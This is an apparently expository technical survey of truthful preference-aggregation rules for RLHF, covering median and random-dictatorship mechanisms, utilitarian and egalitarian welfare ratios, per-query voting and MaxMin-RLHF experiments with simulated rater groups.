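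The proof averages over all angles instead of using the worst one. If a rater is at distance 1 from the best policy and the line between them makes an angle θ with one axis, the gaps along the two axes add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This sum is √2 at the worst angle, 45 degrees, and 4/π on average. In the three-rater example, about 41% of angles give exactly the optimum, (0, 1). The expected total is about 4.59, so the ratio falls from 1.118 to 1.03.

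No one has shown that 4/π is the best possible, and Hastings and Ivkov note that there is no general lower bound for truthful lotteries under this objective. But Barak proves that a rule can't beat 4/π if it only returns points that raters reported. If many raters are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the centre is 1 from each of them, but any point on the circle is 4/π from them on average. This limit applies to random dictatorship, and it holds even for rules that aren't truthful.

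With more traits, the ordinary coordinate-wise median gets slightly worse. Barak cites a proof by Gravin and Jia that its ratio never exceeds about 1.547 and comes close to that figure when there are many traits. The rotated version has the same upper limit, and Barak's lower bound for it is √2 − O(1/√d), which approaches √2 as the number of traits, d, grows. Barak conjectures that √2 is the rotated version's true limit. Until someone proves this, we don't know whether rotation improves the worst case when there are many traits.

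The advantage of rotation also depends on how heavily the objective weights large losses. The power means introduced earlier, when applied to distances, equal the average distance at p = 1 and approach the largest distance as p grows. The average ranks policies in the same order as the total. *Strategic Facility Location with p-Norm Social Costs* (Hastings, 2026) shows that the unrotated median's ratio in the plane is √2 up to p = 2 and then rises towards 2. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) finds that rotation beats √2 only when p is below 2. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) proves the exact ratio with rotation for p below 2. This ratio rises from 1.27 at p = 1 to about 1.35 at p = 1.5.

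### The worst-off rater in the plane

Under the egalitarian objective, the best policy is the centre of the smallest circle that contains every ideal point. The deterministic limit is 2, as with one trait. Any fixed dictator achieves it, because no two points in a circle are farther apart than twice its radius.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen extend their coin toss between the extremes to the plane. Their rule draws the smallest upright rectangle around the reports and returns one of its four corners at random. It is truthful because it works like the one-trait coin toss on each axis. If four raters are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the corners are (±1, ±1). The rater at (1, 0) is 1 away from two corners and √5 away from the other two, so the expected distance is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The optimum is 1, so the ex ante ratio is also about 1.618, which is the rule's worst case. Rotating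 the axes at random before drawing the rectangle lowers the worst-case ratio to just under 1.598.

Ex post, no truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 1.605 in the plane. Ex ante, the best ratio could be anywhere between Barak and Talgam-Cohen's lower bound of about 1.09 and 1.598. The best ratio therefore differs between the two ways of scoring with two traits, as it did with one.

Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*, have a slightly weaker ex post bound with a simpler proof:

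1. Put equal groups of raters at the corners of a triangle with equal sides, each corner 1 from the centre. The distances from any policy to the three corners add up to at least 3, so the policy's expected distance from some corner is at least 1.
2. Move the raters at that corner, one at a time, onto a circle around it whose radius is the triangle's side, √3. Truthfulness means that these moves can't bring the policy closer to the corner on average, or a rater whose ideal is there would gain by lying.
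3. Someone on the circle is now almost directly opposite the policy, so the expected largest distance is about 1 + √3 or more. A policy at the corner would be at most √3 from everyone. The ratio is at least 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577.

This proof replaces the two points in the one-trait proof of 3/2 with a triangle. Barak and Talgam-Cohen reach 1.605 by starting with two points and then moving to a triangle and a circle. Their argument needs enough raters to fill the circle, but not very many. Gomes and colleagues' bound already exceeds 3/2 with 15 raters.

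For small groups, a lottery can still improve on the ratio of 2 ex post. With k raters, the centroid rule returns the average of all reports half the time and a random rater's report the other half. If a rater exaggerates by δ, the average moves by δ/k, which helps that rater by at most δ/(2k) in expectation. The rule also returns the rater's own report with probability 1/(2k), and that report is δ from the rater's ideal, so the expected harm is exactly δ/(2k). Exaggerating therefore gives no expected gain. The ratio is 2 − 1/k, which is 1.67 for three raters but 1.99 for a hundred.

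A second trait can help even when raters disagree about only one. Gomes and colleagues show that if the policy may leave the line on which the raters' ideals lie, a deterministic truthful rule can reach √2, which beats the best lottery on the line. One such rule takes the midpoint of the extreme reports and moves it off the line by half their range. With raters at 0, 2 and 10, the policy has a bluntness of 5 and is 5 steps from the length everyone wants, which puts it 7.07 from the ideal of the rater at 10. If this rater reports 12, the policy moves to a bluntness of 6 and is 6 steps off on length, which puts it 7.21 from that ideal. The rule removes the incentive to exaggerate by making the model worse on a trait nobody disputes, so all the raters would prefer the plain midpoint if they could be trusted to report honestly.

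### Why lotteries stop helping with many traits

Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that with d traits, every truthful lottery has an egalitarian ratio of at least 2 − O(1/√d), both ex ante and ex post. A fixed dictator guarantees a ratio of 2, so with enough traits, randomisation barely improves the worst case.

Their proof starts with a very large group of raters at one point and goes through many stages. Each stage moves the raters at the current point, one at a time, to new points one step away. These new points are placed symmetrically along traits that no earlier stage used. As in the triangle proof, the moves can't reduce the policy's expected distance from the point the raters left.

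Suppose that distance is α. Because the new points are symmetric around the old one, the policy's average squared distance from them is α² + 1. The average distance is slightly less than √(α² + 1), but the difference is small when there are many new directions, so at least one new point is about √(α² + 1) away in expectation. The next stage starts from that point. After T stages, the expected distance for some group of raters is about √T.

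All the raters nevertheless fit inside a much smaller ball. The last point is T steps from the start, and each step is at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras the distance between the two points is √T. The point halfway between them is about √T/2 from every rater. After 100 stages, some rater's expected distance is at least 9.8, although a policy at the halfway point would have been within 5.1 of every rater.

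With 400 traits, the construction gives a lower bound of about 1.63 and uses roughly 3 × 10²⁶ raters. It proves that no single rule can guarantee substantially better than 2 across all numbers of traits and group sizes, but it doesn't prove that the loss must be this large with a thousand raters.

Three papers raised the lower bounds in 2026. Barak and Talgam-Cohen worked independently of the other two groups, while Hastings and Ivkov built on Gomes and colleagues' proof.

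| Paper | Scoring | Lower bound, two traits | Lower bound, d traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | Ex post | 1.577 | 1 + √(d/(2(d + 1))), up to 1.707 |
| Barak and Talgam-Cohen | Ex post | 1.605 | 2 − O(1/√d) |
| Barak and Talgam-Cohen | Ex ante | 1.09 | 2 − O(1/√d) |
| Hastings and Ivkov | Ex post | no separate figure | 2 − e^(−Θ(√d)) − O(k^(−2/(d−1))) |

Hastings and Ivkov's bound approaches 2 fastest as traits are added, provided the group is large enough. They change the length of the steps so that the expected distance grows by a constant factor at each stage, then finish with Gomes and colleagues' move onto a sphere. Their formula includes the term k^(−2/(d−1)), where k is the number of raters and d is the number of traits. With 101 traits and a billion raters, this term is still 0.66, so the bound may be of little use for groups of realistic size.

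### One rule for both objectives

The best known worst-case ratios for truthful rules now compare as follows. A range means that the exact value is unknown.

| Objective | One trait | Two traits | Many traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, no lottery | 1 | 1.41 | at most 1.55 |
| Utilitarian, with a lottery | 1 | at most 1.27 | at most 1.55 |
| Egalitarian, no lottery | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Egalitarian, lottery scored ex ante | 1 | 1.09 to 1.60 | approaches 2 |
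| Egalitarian, lottery scored ex post | 1.5 | 1.605 to 2 | approaches 2 |

The utilitarian price of truthful rating appears only when there is a second disputed trait, and it stays below 1.55. The egalitarian price with a lottery starts at a value that depends on the scoring, but it rises to 2 either way.

A developer with many traits can use one rule for both objectives. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that the randomly rotated median has an egalitarian ratio of exactly 2 for any number of traits. This rule is as good as a dictator for the worst-off rater and far better on total distance. With one trait, by contrast, the coin toss that was optimal ex ante could multiply the total distance by k/2.

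The unrotated median also has an egalitarian ratio of 2 in the plane, but with many traits the ratio approaches 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The problem starts with three traits. If raters are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median on every axis is 0, which puts the policy 1 away from everyone, while a policy at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) would be only 0.82 away. With many traits, taking the median on each axis separately can put the policy as far as √2 radii from the ball's centre, and a rater on the opposite side of the ball is one radius further away. Random rotation keeps the policy's expected distance from the centre to at most one radius, which gives the ratio of 2.

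No comparable bound seems to exist for Nash welfare, and Lam and colleagues leave the two-dimensional case to future work. A Nash score also requires a utility function, not just distances. If all ideal points lie in a circle of diameter 1 and utility is 1 minus distance, always returning the centre gives everyone a utility of at least ½, so the geometric-mean ratio is at most 2. This bound is crude because it comes from a rule that ignores the ratings, and a good truthful rule would presumably do better.

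### Starting from a guess

A developer may already have a good guess of the best policy, perhaps from an earlier round of ratings. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) studies truthful rules that use such a guess. The aim is to do well when the guess is right without doing too badly when it is wrong. The guess must not depend on the current reports, or raters could lie to influence it.

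For the utilitarian objective in the plane, their rule adds copies of the guess to the reports as phantoms and takes the coordinate-wise median. Barak restates the guarantees for c copies per rater, with c between 0 and 1. The ratio is at most √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) when the guess is right and at most √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c) however wrong it is.

| Copies per rater | Guess is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
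| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.16 |

No deterministic truthful rule that treats raters alike has a better trade-off. Barak improves the trade-off for small c by rotating the axes at random. At c = 0.1, this lowers the two guarantees from 1.29 to 1.27 and from 1.58 to 1.56.

A guess is more useful under the egalitarian objective. With one trait, the developer can use the midpoint-or-nearest rule with all its phantoms moved from 1/2 to the guess. The ratio is then 1 if the guess is correct and at most 2 if it is wrong. Because 2 is also the deterministic limit without a guess, using one doesn't make the worst case any worse.

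With two traits, applying the same rule to each axis returns the point closest to the guess within the smallest axis-aligned rectangle containing the reports. A correct guess again gives a ratio of 1, but a wrong one can now lead to a corner far from some raters. With raters at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71), a guess of (5, 5) leads to (1, 1), which is 2.41 from the third rater, while the best policy is 1 from everyone. No case with two traits is worse, so a bad guess raises the egalitarian ratio from 2 to at most 2.41. Under the utilitarian rule, the worst case grows without limit as c approaches 1.

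### Do raters' preferences look like distances?

No one seems to have directly tested how closely the preferences in a reward model match straight-line distance. The fit could well be loose, because a reward model can give any score to any response. Its scores may have several peaks, or they may keep rising along a trait such as accuracy, where raters have no ideal point short of the maximum. Straight-line distance allows only one peak per rater and makes the score fall at the same rate in every direction.

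That last assumption also requires units in which one step of bluntness matters as much as one step of length to every rater. If some raters care mostly about bluntness, the ratios above no longer apply, because they compare sums or maximums of losses that don't reflect what those raters care about.

The coordinate-wise median would still be truthful in that case, since its proof only requires that a rater's loss never falls when the gap on either trait grows. The rotated median might not be. Suppose the axes are rotated by 45 degrees and a rater cares ten times as much about bluntness as about length. If an honest report leads to a policy one step too blunt and one step too long for this rater, they may be able to misreport along one of the rotated axes and move the policy to exactly the right bluntness and two steps too long. This would lower the rater's loss from about 10 to 2, whereas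 under straight-line distance the loss would rise from 1.41 to 2.

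## Rewards that add up over features

Theoretical work on RLHF usually assumes that raters weigh the features of a response, such as its warmth and its detail, rather than that they have ideal points. Each rater has a positive or negative weight for each feature, and the rater's utility is the weighted sum of the features. If a response scores 2 on warmth and 2 on detail, a rater with weights 5 and 2 gets a utility of 5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14. The features can be complicated functions of the text, as long as utility is still their weighted sum.

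### A majority vote on each feature

Suppose the developer can set each feature anywhere between −1 and 1 without changing the others. A rater with a positive weight on warmth then wants warmth at 1, and a rater with a negative weight wants it at −1, whatever values the other features take.

One possible rule takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature and returns the best policy for those medians. With an odd number of raters, the median weight on warmth is positive exactly when more than half the raters have a positive weight on it. The rule therefore sets warmth to 1 if most raters want more of it and to −1 if most want less, which makes it a majority vote on each feature.

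The rule is truthful. A rater who votes against their own preference on a feature can only move that feature the wrong way. Utility adds up over features, and a vote on one feature doesn't affect the others, so the rater can't make up the loss on another feature.

This argument fails if the features constrain each other. Suppose the model can give only two responses, A with warmth 2 and detail 2, and B with warmth 3 and detail 0. Three raters have these weights:

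| Rater | Warmth | Detail | Utility from A | Utility from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 9 |

The median weights are 3 and 2, which give A a score of 10 and B a score of 9, so the rule returns A. If rater 1 claims not to care about detail, the median weight on detail drops to 0 and the rule returns B, which rater 1 prefers.

Full independence is a demanding requirement for a language model. With a single prompt and 20 features, the model would need over a million different responses, one for each combination of high and low feature values. The factor-k loss for truthful rules comes from a linear model without independence, in which each response has its own feature and making one response more likely makes the others less likely.

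### A learner built on medians

A developer has to estimate the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a learner called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which fits weights to each rater's comparisons separately by maximum likelihood (the "MLE") and puts a margin of error around them. It then takes the median across raters and gives each policy the lowest score possible within those margins. It returns the policy for which this score is highest. This helps it avoid policies that look good only because the data contain little about them.

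With d features and n comparisons per rater, a rater who lies gains at most about √(d/n) times a factor that is small when the rater's comparisons are informative about every possible policy. Truthful rating isn't always optimal for the rater, because noisy labels can give a small weight the wrong sign, and the rater may be able to make that less likely by exaggerating.

The bound on the loss of average welfare, leaving out constants, logarithms and the coverage factor, is

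√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters unless each rater also supplies far more data. With 100 raters and 15 features, n, the number of comparisons per rater, must exceed 150,000 before this term falls below 1. The true loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound guarantees little at realistic sample sizes.

The first term is supposed to cover the gap between the median weight, which the learner uses, and the mean weight, which determines average welfare. The term shrinks as more raters join, but the gap remains if the population is skewed. As the sample grows, its median approaches the population median, which equals the population mean only in special cases, such as a symmetric population.

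According to the published paper's abstract, the learner converges to the optimal policy as raters and samples increase, and policy coverage is the only condition given. Coverage concerns which responses the raters compared, so the population could still be skewed. The convergence claim also needs an assumption about how the weights are distributed.

### When most raters barely care

Consider one feature, set to a level z between −1 and 1, that gives a rater with weight w a utility of 1 + wz. Suppose 60% of raters like the feature slightly (w = 0.1) and 40% dislike it strongly (w = −1).

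The median weight is 0.1, so the median rule sets z = 1. The mean weight is −0.34, so average utility is highest at z = −1. Random dictatorship gives z = 1 a 60% chance and z = −1 a 40% chance, for an expected level of 0.2.

| Policy | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule, z = 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship, z = 0.2 on average | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Best for each objective | 1.34 (z = −1) | 1 (z = 0) | 1.24 (z = −1) |

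The median rule has a utilitarian ratio of 2.03 and infinite egalitarian and Nash ratios. Random dictatorship, scored ex ante, has a utilitarian ratio of 1.44, an egalitarian ratio of 1.25 and a Nash ratio of 1.34. These figures depend only on the 60–40 split, so they don't change with the number of raters. The median rule's average utility stays 0.68 below the best even as √(d/k) goes to zero.

If the developer could trust the reports, using the mean weight would solve this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when raters are a random sample of a population, the policy that maximizes the sample's average welfare is nearly as good for the population as the best policy, with an expected loss that shrinks like 1/√k. But raters can gain by exaggerating when the policy depends on the mean. With six raters at 0.1 and four at −1, the weights add up to −3.4, so the policy is z = −1. A single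 rater from the majority could flip it to z = 1 by reporting a weight of 4.

### What truthfulness costs on one feature

The median discards how strongly raters feel, and with one feature every truthful rule has to do the same. All raters with a positive weight want z as high as possible, whether their weight is 0.1 or 1, so a truthful rule can't treat their reports differently and can depend only on the sign of each reported weight.

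We can work out the price exactly if weights lie between −1 and 1 and the number of raters is even. Suppose half the raters are on each side and the rule sets z at 0 or above. It must still choose such a z when the raters in favour are almost indifferent and those against have a weight of −1. Average utility is then at most 1, while z = −1 would have given about 1.5, so the utilitarian price is at least 3/2.

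A truthful rule can reach this. Let q be the share of raters in favour minus the share against, and set

z = 2q / (3 − q²).

For any q, the worst case has one side almost indifferent and the other at full strength. With this formula, the rule's ratio in that case is (3 − q²)/2 whichever side is almost indifferent, so it is never above 3/2.

Under the egalitarian objective, truthful rating involves no loss of welfare here. If raters disagree, any move away from z = 0 pushes somebody's utility below 1, so the middle is the best policy. If they all agree, the best policy is the end they all want. The rule "return the middle unless everyone agrees" depends only on which side each rater is on, and it always achieves the highest possible minimum utility. Under this rule, voting for the side they prefer never gives a rater a worse outcome.

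| Rule on one feature | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (median) | up to 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Random dictatorship | up to 1.52 | up to k/2 | up to 1.44 |
| Middle unless unanimous | up to 2 | 1 | up to 2 |
| Best truthful rule for each objective | 1.5 | 1 | 1.41 |

When rewards depended on distance along one trait, requiring truthful ratings did not reduce utilitarian welfare, because one step mattered equally to every rater. When rewards add up over features, a step can matter ten times more to one rater than to another, and raters can't be induced to report that difference truthfully. This problem doesn't affect the egalitarian objective, because its best policy depends only on whether any raters disagree.

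These prices also depend on giving every rater a utility of 1 at the middle. If we instead rescaled each rater's utility to run from 0 to 2, every weight would become 1 or −1. Majority vote would then maximise average utility, and the utilitarian price would fall to 1. The rescaling removes the conflict by assuming that everyone cares equally, which is false in the 60–40 example.

### Majorities that fail everyone

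With several features, majority voting can leave every rater worse off than the opposite policy would. Suppose three raters each have a different favourite feature, to which they give a weight of 0.98, and give the other two weights of −0.01 each. Utility is 1 plus the weighted sum. Two of the three raters oppose each feature, so the median rule sets all three features to −1 and gives each rater a utility of 0.04, whereas setting all three to 1 would give each rater 1.96.

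All three raters get the same utility, so the ratio is 49 under all three objectives. It grows without limit as the small weights approach zero. The median rule therefore has no guarantee even on the utilitarian objective once there are three features.

| Truthful rule | Each rater expects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Median on each feature | 0.04 | 49 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.68 | 2.88 |
| Every feature at 0 | 1 | 1.96 |
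| Random rater with a round menu | 1.31 | 1.49 |

The last rule picks a rater at random and lets them set the levels of the three features, as long as the squares of the levels add up to at most 1. The rater's best choice is to set the levels in proportion to their weights, so each rater sets their favourite feature near the maximum and the others near zero. Raters do best by reporting honestly because the available choices don't depend on anyone's report. A truthful rule can't compare how strongly two raters feel, but it can use how much one rater cares about warmth compared with detail, which the median also ignores.

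The round menu can itself lower utility, even when the raters agree. If all three raters put a weight of 1/3 on every feature, they would all prefer every feature to be at 1, which gives a utility of 2. Under the round menu, they get only 0.58 on each feature and a utility of 1.58.

The third row of the table is a useful benchmark. If features are independent and no rater's utility can fall below 0, ignoring the ratings and leaving every feature in the middle gives every rater a utility of 1, and no policy gives any rater more than 2. The price is therefore at most 2 on all three objectives, for any number of raters and features. If features are not independent, the price can be k.

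### From features to queries

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the weighted sums but drop the independent features. They suppose that each query to the deployed model offers two responses, and that the model picks the first with a probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives from its own weights. They then summarise the model by its impact, a list with one number per feature. The impact is the average, over all queries, of the feature difference between the two responses multiplied by (the probability of picking the first − ½).

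For example, suppose that in half of all queries the first response has 4 more points of warmth than the second, and in the other half it has 4 more points of detail. A model that picks the warmer response 75% of the time and chooses at random when the responses differ in detail has an impact of ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 on warmth and 0 on detail. A rater with weights of 3 on warmth and 1 on detail gets a welfare of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Welfare is measured relative to a model that always chooses at random, so a rater with negative welfare would be better off with random choices.

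The main theorem is that if a probability is chosen independently for each query, some single model has the same impact, and so gives each rater the same welfare as those probabilities would, either exactly or as closely as desired. A developer can therefore let raters vote query by query and still end up with one ordinary model.

The theorem guarantees the same welfare, though the answers may differ. Suppose three queries are equally common. One response to the first query has an extra point of warmth, one response to the second has an extra point of detail, and one response to the third has an extra point of each.

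| Does the rater want the extra? | Weights (warmth, detail) | Warmth | Detail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1, −2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater B | −2, 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater C | 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority favours more warmth and favours more detail, but rejects a response with more of both. No weighted sum of the features can produce all three answers. However, the third answer cancels the first two, so together they have zero impact on each feature, the same as a model that decides every query by coin toss. Each rater's gains and losses under the majority's answers also cancel, so all three raters are exactly as well off with the coin toss.

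Voting by query is truthful under any scheme in which extra votes for a response never make it less likely to be chosen. Each vote affects only one query, and welfare adds up over queries, so an honest report casts the best possible vote on every query. In the earlier example with responses A and B, raters 1 and 2 would outvote rater 3 and get B, so rater 1 would have no reason to lie.

### A random dictator inside one model

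If the probability of a response equals its share of the votes, voting by query becomes random dictatorship with a new draw for each query. The theorem turns this into one fixed model, which in the three-query example is again the coin-tossing model. The match is exact only if the model never has to give a response with probability 1. If all raters agree on every query, for instance, the model would need infinitely large weights, so the developer can only approach the target.

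The developer must fix each rater's chance of being drawn before seeing the reports. Honesty is a best strategy whatever these chances are, so raters don't need to know them.

Ordinary pooled RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if training and deployment use the same mix of queries, the pooled model has the same impact as picking a random rater for each query and copying the label that rater would give. If each rater always labels a given query the same way and supplies the same share of labels on every query, this is exactly random dictatorship. Developers who pool such labels therefore get the welfare loss of random dictatorship, whether or not any rater would have lied.

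The 60–40 example shows why that loss has no upper limit when the coin-tossing model is assigned zero welfare. On this scale, random dictatorship has an average welfare of −0.34 × 0.2 = −0.068, which is worse than random answers, while the best policy achieves 0.34.

No other truthful rule can avoid this. Suppose two raters disagree on the only query. A truthful rule must give the same answer whichever rater cares far more, but it would have to favour the one who cares more to have positive average welfare in both cases. The utilitarian price is therefore infinite on this scale, although it is 1.5 for the same feature when the coin toss is worth 1 to everybody.

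### Limits on harm

A developer may want high average welfare without sacrificing anyone too badly. In impact space this is a standard linear program: maximise average welfare, subject to a minimum for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several possible floors:

- zero, so that nobody does worse than under random answers
- what the rater would get from random dictatorship
- a loss of at most some fraction of the most the rater could gain
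- the highest minimum that any policy can achieve, which is the max-min objective.

With the last floor, the program returns the max-min policy with the highest average. This breaks ties under the egalitarian objective and avoids policies that could be changed to benefit some raters without making any others worse off.

The solution always has the form of a utilitarian policy with adjusted weights. Raters who would otherwise fall below their floor get just enough extra weight in the average to reach it, and everyone else keeps their original weight.

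In the 60–40 example, the unrestricted optimum leaves each majority rater 0.1 worse off and has an average of 0.34. A floor of −0.05 for everyone stops z at −0.5 and halves the average to 0.17. A floor of zero forces z = 0, which reduces the average to 0. Protecting some people from a very small loss can thus eliminate the entire gain of people who care a great deal.

These rules assume honest reports. With the floor at −0.05, a rater with a weight of 0.1 could claim a weight of 1. The program would then have to stop at z = −0.05, and the rater's true loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. Expressing the floor as a fraction of each rater's own best outcome removes the benefit of this lie, because exaggerating raises the reported loss and the allowed loss together. But the objective still averages reported weights, so a rater can still benefit from exaggerating.

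Under the max-min floor, raters cannot gain by misreporting when there is one feature, but they can when there are two. Suppose one rater has a weight of 1 on both warmth and detail, and another has −1 on warmth and 3 on detail. The max-min policy sets both features to 1, which gives each rater a welfare of 2. If the second rater reports a weight of only 1 on detail, they appear worse off than they are, so the policy lowers warmth to 0. Their true welfare rises to 3, and the first rater's falls to 1.

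| Rule | Truthful? |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each query | Yes |
| Random dictatorship, as a lottery or as one model | Yes |
| Pooled RLHF, choosing between two responses | Only if raters never waver |
| Highest average welfare | No |
| Highest average welfare with limits on harm, including max-min | No |

### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the framework to four collections of human choices, and treat the recorded choices as honest:

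- Kidney allocation: people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, with about 400 comparisons each. The patients differed in five features, such as years of life gained and years waiting.
- Food distribution: 19 people involved with the 412 Food Rescue programme each made 45 choices between possible recipients of donated food, described by seven features.
- Trolley problems: participants in the Moral Machine experiment chose which of two groups to save. The groups contained up to 20 types of character, and the analysis uses people with 100 to 500 answers.
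- Language-model responses: 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, each with at least 20 answers, compared responses that the analysis reduces to 15 features.

They fitted a set of weights for each person, then compared the utilitarian optimum, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship as a single model, and the utilitarian optimum with limits on harm. They give a figure for the average loss only for random dictatorship.

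| Choices | Average majority margin | Loss of average welfare | Utilitarian ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 1.19 |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% | 1.35 |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 1.45 |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 1.72 |

The majority margin is the share of people on the larger side of a query minus the share on the smaller side, so an 80 to 20 split has a margin of 0.60. The loss falls as the margin rises, and the unlimited loss of the worst case does not occur.

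If everyone cared equally about every query and all margins were the same, the share of the best average welfare that random dictatorship keeps would equal the margin. It would then lose 40% for language-model responses. The actual loss is 26%, presumably because people agree more on the queries where more is at stake. Majority voting by query is also truthful and might well lose less, but the comparison doesn't include it.

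The results for the worst-off raters appear in charts, without stated values. On the language-model data, the utilitarian optimum, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each leave some annotators worse off than random answers would. When the models choose almost deterministically, welfare varies least between people under random dictatorship in all four datasets. The limits on harm keep everyone at or above the chosen floor, but average welfare falls as the floor rises towards zero. A few annotators cause most of that loss, and leaving one of them out of the data would benefit everyone else.

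The experiments don't include strategic raters, so they don't show how much would be lost by imposing the harm limits if people exaggerated to get protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting isn't yet a major issue for chatbots but will probably matter more as models make more consequential decisions.

The weighted sums describe preferences fairly well. Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features to allow for diminishing returns and tested which model better predicted held-out choices. The squares clearly helped only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. If preferences did include the squared terms, the utilitarian policy based on plain sums would lose 1.1% of average welfare in the kidney dataset and at most 4.0% in the others.

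The trolley figures are less reliable. In a sample of 200 participants, the fitted weights predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices. Their average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving both options a 50% chance every time. Errors in individual weights make people look more divided than they are. Random dictatorship acts on each person's errors, while the utilitarian average cancels many of them out, so the 41.8% loss is probably too high.

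## Training a language model for its worst-off raters

Researchers have trained language models on the egalitarian objective, mostly by building on the method introduced in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). The method protects groups of raters rather than individuals, and it assumes that everyone labels honestly.

### Why one reward model fails a minority

Suppose 80% of raters prefer response y to response z and choose it 90% of the time, while the other 20% prefer z just as strongly. In the pooled labels, y wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts y about 1.05 points ahead. The true gap is 2.2 points for both groups, in favour of y for the majority and z for the minority. The pooled reward therefore ranks the two responses in the wrong order for the minority, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it.

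Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a group loses compared with a policy trained only for that group. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Distinctiveness affects the bound more than size does, since shrinking a group from 20% to 1% of the raters raises 1 − η only from 0.8 to 0.99.

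Researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters, trained one reward model on everyone's labels, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices. Its accuracy for the minority fell quickly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With twice as many raters in the majority, the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

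### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off one

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group. Developers usually don't know who belongs together, so the method infers the groups from the labels by a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's labels most likely.
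3. Refit each reward model to the labels of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

The policy should then maximise

min over groups u of (average reward r_u) − β × KL(policy, reference model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Training starts from the reference model, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it.

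At each training step, the developer estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. The developer then makes one reinforcement-learning update to the policy, aiming to increase that group's reward minus the penalty. If this leaves another group worst off, the next update uses that group's reward instead.

The minimum applies to each group's average over prompts and responses, so it is an ex ante score. A group that gets excellent answers to half its questions and useless answers to the rest can still look well served. The minimum also doesn't protect raters who disagree with their own group, because each group's reward model pools its members' ratings.

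### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews from openings in the IMDb dataset. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both groups.

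The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three datasets, each with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. The training data had 30 raters from each group, and the procedure sorted all of them into the right groups by the fourth round. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the win rates for the first and second groups.

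| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The 1:1 row seems the fairest comparison, because the reward models for max-min training also came from evenly split groups. Compared with that row, max-min training raises the second group's win rate by 2 to 8 points and doesn't lower the first group's. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the main evidence is that the differences are in the same direction in all three datasets.

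### When the worst-off group is also small

A small group supplies few labels, so max-min training may optimise a badly estimated reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority needed a share of about 20% before MaxMin-RLHF brought it close to parity with the majority. The error in a group's reward model falls as one over the square root of the number of labels that group supplies. With 10,000 labels and a 1% minority, the minority's reward model is trained on 100 labels, and its error is about ten times what all 10,000 would give.

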